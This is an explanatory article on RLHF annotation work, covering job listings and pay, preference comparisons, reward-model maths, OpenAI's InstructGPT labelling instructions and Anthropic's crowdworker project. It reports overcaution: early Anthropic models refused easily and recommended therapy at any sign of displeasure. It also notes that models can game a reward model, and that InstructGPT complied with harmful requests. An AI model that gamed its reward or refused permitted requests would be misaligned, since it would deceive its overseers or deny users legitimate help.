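# The work of RLHF specialists: comparing answers, writing rationales and stress-testing models

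## What an RLHF specialist does and how a judgement reaches the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. An RLHF specialist is paid to make these judgements. Most specialists also explain their choices in writing, write example answers, try to provoke the model into bad behaviour and check one another's work. Job titles vary widely, and "annotator" is the usual general term.

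RLHF specialists are needed because pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, only teaches it to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which also had RLHF and other later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. No one has written a formula that identifies the better answer to an arbitrary request, so RLHF relies on people, who can usually pick the better of two answers even when they could not have written either.

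The method began with simulated robots and video games. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the clip that better fitted a task description of a sentence or two. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and most tasks needed no more than five hours of choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT project extended the method to general requests in 2022.

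### Employers, titles and pay

Some AI laboratories recruit annotators themselves. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, advertises for "data annotation specialists", and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, for "AI tutors". Other laboratories buy the work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and gather data for their models, quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses several data work platforms to engage and manage the people who choose between outputs, evaluate them and test them for weaknesses. Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit annotators and sell their work to developers. Freelance marketplaces also supply annotators, and a single project may mix these sources. Stiennon and colleagues found their annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge.

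Adverts from 2026 suggest what employers want. For the generalist post in *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (2026), Cohere requires no degree but looks for at least a year in annotation, content moderation, research or similar work. Applicants complete a writing sample and an annotation test. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026) is for people who can consistently judge sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing text. For the humanities post in *AI Tutor* (2026), xAI wants deep knowledge of a field such as history or philosophy and prefers a doctorate. These tutors look for anachronisms, misused sources and claims that go beyond the evidence.

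Posts that require narrower expertise tend to pay more. LinkedIn runs a marketplace for AI training work, where *Red Team harmful Manipulation Evaluation AI Trainer, $100-$120/hour* (2026) seeks specialists in behavioural science, online safety or related fields with at least three years' experience. But Claru's *RLHF Preference Annotator* (2026), a data vendor's listing, requires no degree and treats analytical writing as the most important skill, yet offers more than either of Cohere's posts.

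| Employer and role | Posted in 2026 | Advertised hourly pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claru, preference annotator | February | US$60–85 | Remote, typically 20–30 hours a week |
| LinkedIn, red-teaming trainer | March | US$100–120 | Fee per project; the hourly figure is an estimate |
| Cohere, safety specialist | June | CA$45 or US$40 | Includes hazard pay of CA$15 or US$10; at least 16 hours a week |
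| Cohere, generalist | July | CA$30 | Contractor in Canada, 16 hours a week |
| xAI, humanities tutor | September | US$35–75 | Employee or contractor; the range is for US candidates |

A job advert shows what a company offers, but not how many hours an annotator gets or how much they earn in a year. Cohere tells applicants to expect both work and pay to fluctuate because continuous work "is not guaranteed". Some advertised pay ranges are too wide to be very informative, such as the $15 to $150 an hour in Labelbox's *AI Training for Technical Writers (Freelance, Remote)*.

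### The tasks in a working session

Claru's annotators choose their own shifts and work in sessions of three to six hours. A session at any of these employers may begin with writing prompts, the requests that the model will answer. The prompts determine which topics the training covers. Some imitate ordinary users, while others contain a deliberate difficulty.

The central task is comparison. The annotator reads two responses to one prompt and records a preference, often on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the annotator has to choose one. If both responses contain errors, the annotator picks the less bad one, and the model can still learn from the choice.

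Many employers also want a rationale, a written explanation of the judgement. Claru expects two or three sentences on what is good and what is wrong in a response. Annotators may also write model answers from scratch, or edit a weak response until it meets the specification. Unlike comparisons, these answers are examples that the developer can train the model to imitate directly. Some annotators help write rubrics, which are lists of separately scored criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet.

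In red teaming, the annotator tries to make the model fail. LinkedIn's contributors write prompts that might draw out manipulative behaviour, run them, save the outputs and grade the risk. Cohere wants its annotators to document failures so that engineers can reproduce them, since a failure they cannot reproduce is hard to fix. Annotators also review colleagues' submissions and attend calibration sessions, where a team works through the same hard cases until its members apply the guidelines in the same way. Cohere asks annotators to flag cases the guidelines do not cover rather than guess, reasoning that one misjudgement, repeated at scale, degrades a model.

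### From one comparison to a changed model

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. First, the developer trains the pretrained model on example questions and answers so that it responds to requests. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons how to score any response. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model further.

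In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response bluntly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and tells the user to rest. An annotator prefers the warmer response. The developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses, but usually discards the strength of the preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

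The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into one number, r. Training connects these numbers to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers one response to another at σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters; adding ten to both changes nothing. For each comparison, training then tries to reduce the loss

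loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

with log the natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when the reward model already gives the chosen response a much higher score, and large when it has the order wrong.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm response 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training widens the gap a little. If the annotator was tired and clicked the wrong button, the blunt response is recorded as the preferred one. The gap becomes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, the probability falls to 0.31, and the loss rises to 1.17. Training now pushes the scores in the opposite direction. The strength of the push on the gap is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. This is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one, so a mistake pushes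 more than twice as hard as a correct judgement on the same pair.

A wrong label has less effect when there are many comparisons. If nine annotators in ten choose the warm response and one chooses the other by mistake, the total loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. The warm response still scores higher, but by less than if all ten had agreed. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The predicted probability of any recorded choice then cannot fall below 0.05, so the loss from one wrong label cannot exceed about 3.0, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

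Neither remedy helps with an error that most annotators share. If they tend to choose responses that are longer, have more elaborate formatting or agree with the user, the reward model learns to give higher scores for those traits. Lambert counts all three among the known biases of preference data. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than a preference for agreement, which guidelines seldom mention because few people would think to include it.

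Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads most of these answers. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons from their summary project, and the reward model extends judgements like those to text that no one has judged. This is also where it can go wrong, since a language model may find answers that score well without being good. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

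R = r − β log(π_new / π_old)

Here π_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_old is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become far more probable needs a correspondingly high score to offset the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's text similar to what the reward model was trained on, and makes the model less likely to settle into one style of answer.

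Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

The process usually repeats, because comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, and they lose value as the model changes. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the early weeks are used for calibration and a larger share of the early batches is thrown away. A small contract of this kind costs about $500,000. Some judgements never reach a model, and Lambert thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on data they did not use in a final model.

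RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. Models also supply many of the judgements that once came only from people. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert reports that academic studies find model-written comparisons about as useful as human ones, while leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Those laboratories do not publish the proportions of human and model comparisons they use.

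### What "better" means, and how employers check it

Comparing answers requires a standard, and many projects use one that Anthropic researchers set out before the company had released a product. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes the goal as an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and defines each word in relation to a particular group of people. A helpful assistant always tries to do what is in those people's best interests, an honest one always tries to give them accurate information and avoid deceiving them, and a harmless one always tries to avoid doing anything that harms them.

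Their practical notes are more useful to someone comparing two responses. Helpfulness includes being concise, asking for missing information and redirecting a request that rests on a misunderstanding. Honesty includes calibration, meaning that an assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It also covers what the assistant says about its own abilities. Harmlessness includes avoiding offensive or discriminatory language, politely refusing to help with a dangerous act, and taking care with advice that could have serious consequences.

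The criteria can conflict. Askell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants help building a bomb to use against others, where helping that person would harm other people. An honest answer may also hurt the user who asked for it. Their definitions don't specify how much of one quality to give up for another, so the annotator or the guidelines must decide. These judgements are still hard to make. Claru's *Language Model Feedback Analyst* (2026) describes a job rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and Claru warns that many of the comparisons are "genuinely difficult".

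Employers commonly check such judgements in two ways. The first is to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same judgement on the same item. The raw percentage makes annotators look more consistent than they are, because two people who chose by coin toss would still agree about half the time. Researchers therefore often report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a raw agreement of 77% gives a kappa of 0.54. The second way is to compare the annotator's answer with a gold label, a reference judgement usually set by the researchers.

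Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that gold labels assume the annotator's job is to judge as the designers would. An annotator recruited to represent the public has no reason to match the designers or the other annotators. Stiennon and colleagues plainly wanted their annotators to judge as the researchers would. An earlier project had produced summaries that its annotators rated highly and its researchers did not, so the team trained its own annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), so even an annotator who perfectly imitated one researcher would have disagreed with another on about a quarter of the pairs.

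## Ranking answers by written instructions: OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so a customer who typed a request might get back more requests like it instead of an answer. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements that OpenAI used to change this behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose these annotators and includes part of their instructions.

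OpenAI found the contractors on Upwork and through Scale AI. According to *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article for Scale (Andresen, 2022), none of them were programmers, although the finished model could do some basic coding. The contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers and later compared finished models.

At first the annotators also had to write the prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely phrased anything as an instruction. Some of these prompts could be about anything, as long as the tasks varied. Others imitated uses that companies had described in their applications for access to the model. A separate annotator turned the applications into vague task descriptions so that no applicant could be identified. Once an early InstructGPT model was available, most prompts came from customers who tried it on OpenAI's website, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train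 on what they typed. Customers wrote about 27,000 of the 33,000 prompts in the ranking data used for training.

### The screening test

Earlier RLHF projects at OpenAI had mostly dealt with summaries, but InstructGPT's users could ask for anything, including violent, sexual or political material. OpenAI wanted annotators who would notice such material, so it gave candidates a four-part test.

In one part, candidates flagged sensitive speech, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had already labelled the same prompts and answers, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. In another part, candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from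 1 to 7.

The remaining part was a self-assessment: "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive material about many groups. For legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked them which topics and groups they knew about.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on comparisons and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The self-assessment had no correct answer, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

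The 75% cutoff was slightly higher than the rate at which Stiennon and colleagues' researchers had agreed with one another. OpenAI was looking for people who already judged answers much as its own researchers did.

### What the instructions asked for

New annotators went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI revised the instructions during the project as it found confusing passages and changed its mind about what to measure. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations, in which annotators judged finished models.

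The annotator began by working out what the user wanted. Some prompts asked directly for something, such as a story about a wise frog. Others gave several examples of a pattern or the first line of a text to continue. If the task was very unclear, the annotator skipped it.

A helpful answer followed the user's intention and helped with the task. It used clear language and addressed the question the user meant to ask, even if the wording was wrong. It did not assume that "football" meant the American game or that "the president" meant the American president. If an instruction was too confusing, a helpful answer asked for clarification and explained the problem. Annotators also marked down rambling, repetition and context invented without need. For example, a reply to an email was not supposed to make up a prior engagement, but a letter to Socrates could include invented details because the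 task required them.

A truthful answer was accurate and did not mislead. A summary could contain only information from the source. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer had to reject the premise, and OpenAI told annotators that "It's not totally clear" was not good enough. OpenAI used "truthful" instead of Askell and colleagues' term "honest" because honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, which the researchers had no way to inspect.

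The instructions defined a harmless answer as one that did not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. It also had to treat people with respect, avoid bad real-world advice and not promote illegal activity. It could contain sexual or violent writing only if the user had asked for it. Earlier in the project, annotators had marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

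Annotators answered these yes-or-no questions for each answer and rated its overall quality from 1 to 7. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst, giving answers of similar quality the same rank.

The hardest part of the instructions concerned answers that were better in one respect and worse in another. For most tasks, annotators were to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They made an exception when three conditions held together:

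- the other answer was much more helpful;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, the annotator gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, meaning the person the task would affect most. If this was unclear, the annotator marked a tie. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

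### One prompt and four answers

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt, and the annotator sees these four invented answers.

| Answer | Advice | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blot the stain, soak it in hydrogen peroxide and dish soap, rinse and wash | Wrongly adds that tannins make wine red (the pigments are anthocyanins) |
| B | Rinse the shirt in cold water and wash it | Accurate but brief |
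| C | Soak the shirt in bleach mixed with ammonia | The mixture gives off toxic gas |
| D | Throw the shirt away, because wine stains are permanent | False, and wastes the shirt |

B is more truthful than A, so under the general rule B ranks first. But A is much more helpful, its mistake about pigments is slight, and laundry is not a high-stakes domain, so the exception applies and A ranks above B. The customer-assistant test gives the same result, since most people with a stained shirt would rather have the full method.

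B is more truthful and more helpful than D, so it ranks above D. Neither C nor D is useful, and they are bad in different ways, so the annotator asks which is more likely to harm the user. The user would lose a shirt by following D but could be injured by following C. The ranking is therefore A, B, D, C.

A medical question would change the order of the top two answers. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child. One answer is thorough but gets the dose slightly wrong, and the other briefly and correctly tells the parent to follow the label or ask a pharmacist. The brief answer ranks higher, even if the thorough one is much more helpful in other ways, because the exception does not cover medical advice.

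These rules still left a lot to the annotator's judgment. OpenAI did not specify how large a difference counted as "much more helpful", and two careful people could follow the same instructions and rank the answers differently.

### Why OpenAI asked for rankings

The wine ranking contains six comparisons: A beats B, D and C; B beats D and C; and D beats C. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. OpenAI showed its annotators between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 comparisons.

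Ranking saves work mainly by reducing how much annotators read. An annotator who judged the same six pairs separately would have to read 12 answers instead of four, and for 36 pairs, 72 instead of nine. Sorting nine answers takes more thought than choosing between two, which offsets part of the saving. A ranking also prevents an annotator from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The disadvantage is that the comparisons are not independent. An annotator who misreads A and puts it last creates three wrong comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons together, meaning that it learned too much about the particular answers in the training data and became worse at judging new ones. Each answer appeared in up to K − 1 comparisons, so a single pass through the data could train the reward model on the same answer several times.

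They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here Σ adds up the results for every pair in the ranking, and the expression after it is the same as for a single comparison. Without the division, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four. This method also saved computing power, because the reward model processed each answer once instead of once per comparison.

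The researchers discarded ties, so an annotator who ranked two of four answers equally would have supplied five comparisons instead of six. Including ties, the 33,207 training prompts would have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many answers each prompt had.

### Different priorities in training and testing

The trade-off rules above applied to the final evaluations. For the training data, OpenAI had told annotators to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness.

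The difference matters most when a user asks for something harmful. If a user requests a persuasive article claiming that a safe vaccine causes infertility, one answer might be a convincing article, while another might decline and correct the claim. Under the training priority, annotators would rank the article higher because it does what the user asked. Under the evaluation rules, they would rank the correction higher because the article is false and the subject is medical.

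Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Training for these qualities would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, but the acceptable level of risk varied between applications, and the model might have learned to refuse innocent requests too. They left the problem to later work.

OpenAI therefore decided which value came first, and could reverse the order by changing the instructions, while the annotators decided how the values applied to a particular answer. The researchers acknowledged that they had trained the model to follow their own preferences as well as the annotators', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers also had some influence, since their prompts determined what the annotators judged. The customers were not a cross-section of the public either, because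 OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Anthropic's looser instructions left more decisions to the individual annotator.

Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the annotators' instructions. The model usually did what users asked even if this could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that expressed uncertainty.

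The model could also fail to learn the guidance because the prompts did not cover the relevant situation. When a user asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers thought the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge such premises.

### How often they agreed, and what the training achieved

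Annotators who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI hired a "held-out" group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). If chance agreement was 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55.

Oddly, the unscreened annotators agreed with each other more than the screened ones did, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why. The screening may still have worked, because it selected people who agreed with the researchers, and two annotators can agree with each other while both disagree with the researchers. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator label each comparison, so it could not identify most of the prompts on which people would have disagreed.

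The reward model's predictions matched these judgements about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In a separate experiment, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in those four groups and 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out.

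In the best-known result, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). That share fell to 71% (±4 points) when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen introduction to help it follow instructions. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. That figure does not include the cost of the annotators.

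The annotators were judging a model that had learned from their own choices, which could have inflated these results. The held-out group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which provides some reassurance. The test prompts also came from people using InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the results hardly changed. Neither check shows whether the customers who wrote the prompts would have made the same choices.

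Annotators also recorded specific faults. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

Existing datasets could not easily have replaced the annotators' work. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Public datasets tend to contain tasks a program can grade, such as classification and questions with known answers. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

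### Who the annotators were

OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, but none had a doctorate. With so few replies, each person accounts for more than five percentage points.

The same people answered questions about the job. All 19 said that the instructions were clear and that they were glad to have done the work, and 18 found it enjoyable and engaging. Six found it repetitive and seven did not. Seventeen thought their pay was fair, and the other two neither agreed nor disagreed.

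These answers are encouraging, but they come from roughly half of a small team that had passed a selective test and could talk directly to the researchers. People who disliked the work may have left or ignored the survey, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise the company paying them. OpenAI did not publish the hourly rate, so readers cannot judge whether it was fair.

### From labelling instructions to the Model Spec

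Lambert (2023) drew partly on OpenAI's instructions when writing *Comparison Labeling Instructions* for a chatbot project, but had annotators judge only which answer they personally found more useful. There were no separate rules for truthfulness or harm.

In 2024 OpenAI released a longer public document, the first Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF, and would also explore how far models could learn from the text directly. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form at the time of publication.

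By March 2026 OpenAI no longer presented the Model Spec mainly as a guide for trainers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the intended readers as users, developers, researchers, policymakers and OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI still trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, but does not say whether annotators work from the Spec, from more detailed guidelines based on it, or from something else.

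The Spec also settles conflicts differently. The 2022 annotators weighed helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness, while the Spec ranks instructions by authority in a "chain of command". Some rules are fixed, so a model should refuse to help build a bomb whatever the user says. Others are defaults that users can change. If a user asks the model to insult them as a joke, it should normally comply, because the request outranks the default rule against abuse. Under the 2022 training priority, helpfulness came first in both cases.

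OpenAI illustrates the rules with short pairs of good and bad answers, much like the comparisons an annotator makes. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer gives the plan, and the bad one opens with a request that the user justify the business ethically. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one person can write an answer and another can tell whether it clearly follows them, even if some borderline cases remain.

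OpenAI has continued to revise the Spec. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), four years after InstructGPT mishandled one in a question about socks. In October it reorganised the document around five values, which are care, honesty and transparency, human agency, keeping harm to a minimum, and being faithful to what people intend (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, 2026).

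The October version drops most of the detailed advice on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that style should depend on each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and the context. That is hard to apply to work like the InstructGPT annotators' because they judged prompts from strangers and could not see how anyone would use the answers.

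Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. They would not help an annotator with those cases either, and people go back to the instructions mainly when a case is difficult.

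## Choosing by one's own judgement: Anthropic's crowdworkers and the meaning of disagreement

In April 2022 Anthropic published an RLHF project that gave annotators much more freedom than OpenAI had given those working on InstructGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were not trying to define "helpful" or "harmless", so they mostly let annotators interpret the words as they saw fit. They called the annotators crowdworkers because they recruited them through websites where people take on small paid tasks.

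### Two replies at every turn

Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts in live conversation with a model, whereas InstructGPT's mostly judged replies to customers' prompts. An annotator typed a message, saw two replies and picked one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the annotator could ask a follow-up question or request a change, and then see two more replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

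The task came in two versions. In the helpfulness version, annotators asked for help with any text-only task, such as editing a document or discussing a decision, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness version, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic warned them that they might see upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

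Annotators also chose a button on a scale between the two replies to show how strongly they preferred one. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. They instructed annotators to choose a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or both had serious problems, so that the model would not learn from a bad example.

The annotators did have some guidance. They were to look for the kind of help that a friend or an expert would give, and their instructions included worked examples. In one, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is "terrible" because the model has no access to fares. A good reply admits this, suggests a search engine and offers a rough estimate. Annotators were also not to reward a reply about introducing a new dog to the family cat in which the model claims to have consulted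 its son, who is good with animals.

The instructions also asked annotators to check specific claims and warned that the model often invented websites. Annotators still often preferred replies with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but they noted that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to expose.

The researchers collected the comparisons in three stages, with better models each time.

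| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several drafts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

In the last stage, annotators from Upwork could also edit a reply. Anthropic then recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits made up less than 10% of that stage's data.

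### Selecting annotators by their writing

Anthropic began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) who held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers read conversations by only the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data at that point. They kept those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies. Unlike OpenAI, they did not test whether candidates agreed with the researchers.

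The selected group grew to about 30 people, roughly half of them from Upwork. MTurk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, and its workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and raised the rate for one task after annotators pointed out that the model was slow. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with the group every day on Slack.

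Anthropic tried to measure the quality of the work by having annotators review one another's conversations and rate each choice, but agreement between the reviewer and the original annotator was a poor guide to quality. The better reply became harder to identify as conversations became more sophisticated, so people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. An employer that selected for agreement would have lost some of these people.

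The reward model had the same difficulty, predicting annotators' choices less accurately as the replies improved. The final version was correct 74% of the time for replies from the starting model, 70% for the best-of-several replies and 67% for replies from the RLHF models.

### Why choosing the more harmful reply caused problems

Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more harmful reply because it wanted to see how far a determined user could push the model, and it published a separate study of these attacks. For training, the reply the annotator rejected counted as the better one.

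The trouble came from continuing the conversation. Suppose an annotator asks for help robbing a bank, and the model offers two replies, a refusal and a rough plan. The annotator chooses the plan and asks for more detail. Because the model has already agreed to help, its next two replies may both be harmful. The one the annotator rejects still counts as good, even if it is only slightly less harmful than the other.

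The best reply might explain why the robbery would hurt people and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiator" for a model that could do this. Their data contained almost no examples of such replies after the first turn, so the model could learn from it what to avoid but not what to do instead.

The model learned to refuse because this was an easier way to score well. Replying "I can't answer that" only requires recognising a harmful request, whereas a helpful answer requires knowledge and skill. Early models were far too cautious, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because they had been trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

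A reward model trained mainly on one type of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to a robber is also the more harmful one. Training on both types worked better, especially with large reward models. The researchers reduced the excessive caution by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and advised other developers to have annotators choose the better reply at each turn.

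In early versions of the project, annotators had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes, so the researchers concluded that the instructions would have to openly address the conflict between the two steps.

### What 63% agreement can mean

Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons that the annotators had judged and agreed with them about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. For Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, researchers and annotators agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's sample may have been unusually hard, because the reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

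A simple model turns agreement into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a better reply, and that two people judge it independently, each choosing correctly with probability q. They agree if both are right, which has probability q², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². Therefore

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For an agreement of 0.63, the solution above one-half is

q = ½ × [1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)] ≈ 0.755

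So two people who disagree on more than a third of the pairs could each be right about three-quarters of the time. On the same assumptions, 77% agreement implies an accuracy of about 87%. If each person is right 75.5% of the time, taking a majority vote raises accuracy to 85% with three people and 90% with five.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. One is that researchers and annotators are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the annotators were right only 66% of the time. Another is that all pairs are equally difficult. If everyone got the same 26% of pairs right and guessed on the rest, they would also agree 63% of the time, but their accuracy would be 63% instead of 75.5%.

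The model also assumes that people make mistakes independently. This seems wrong in the case of dead links, which fooled many annotators, and asking more people does not correct an error that most of them share. Anthropic's reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant said it did not know. The other reply gave a detailed explanation but put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538). The reward models strongly preferred the detailed reply.

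The most important assumption is that a right answer exists. Suppose instead that 75.5% of people prefer the warm reply to the nervous presenter, 24.5% prefer the blunt one, and nobody has made a mistake. Two people chosen at random would still agree 63% of the time, and a majority vote of three would still choose the warm reply 85% of the time. But the vote would be overruling about a quarter of the population instead of correcting errors.

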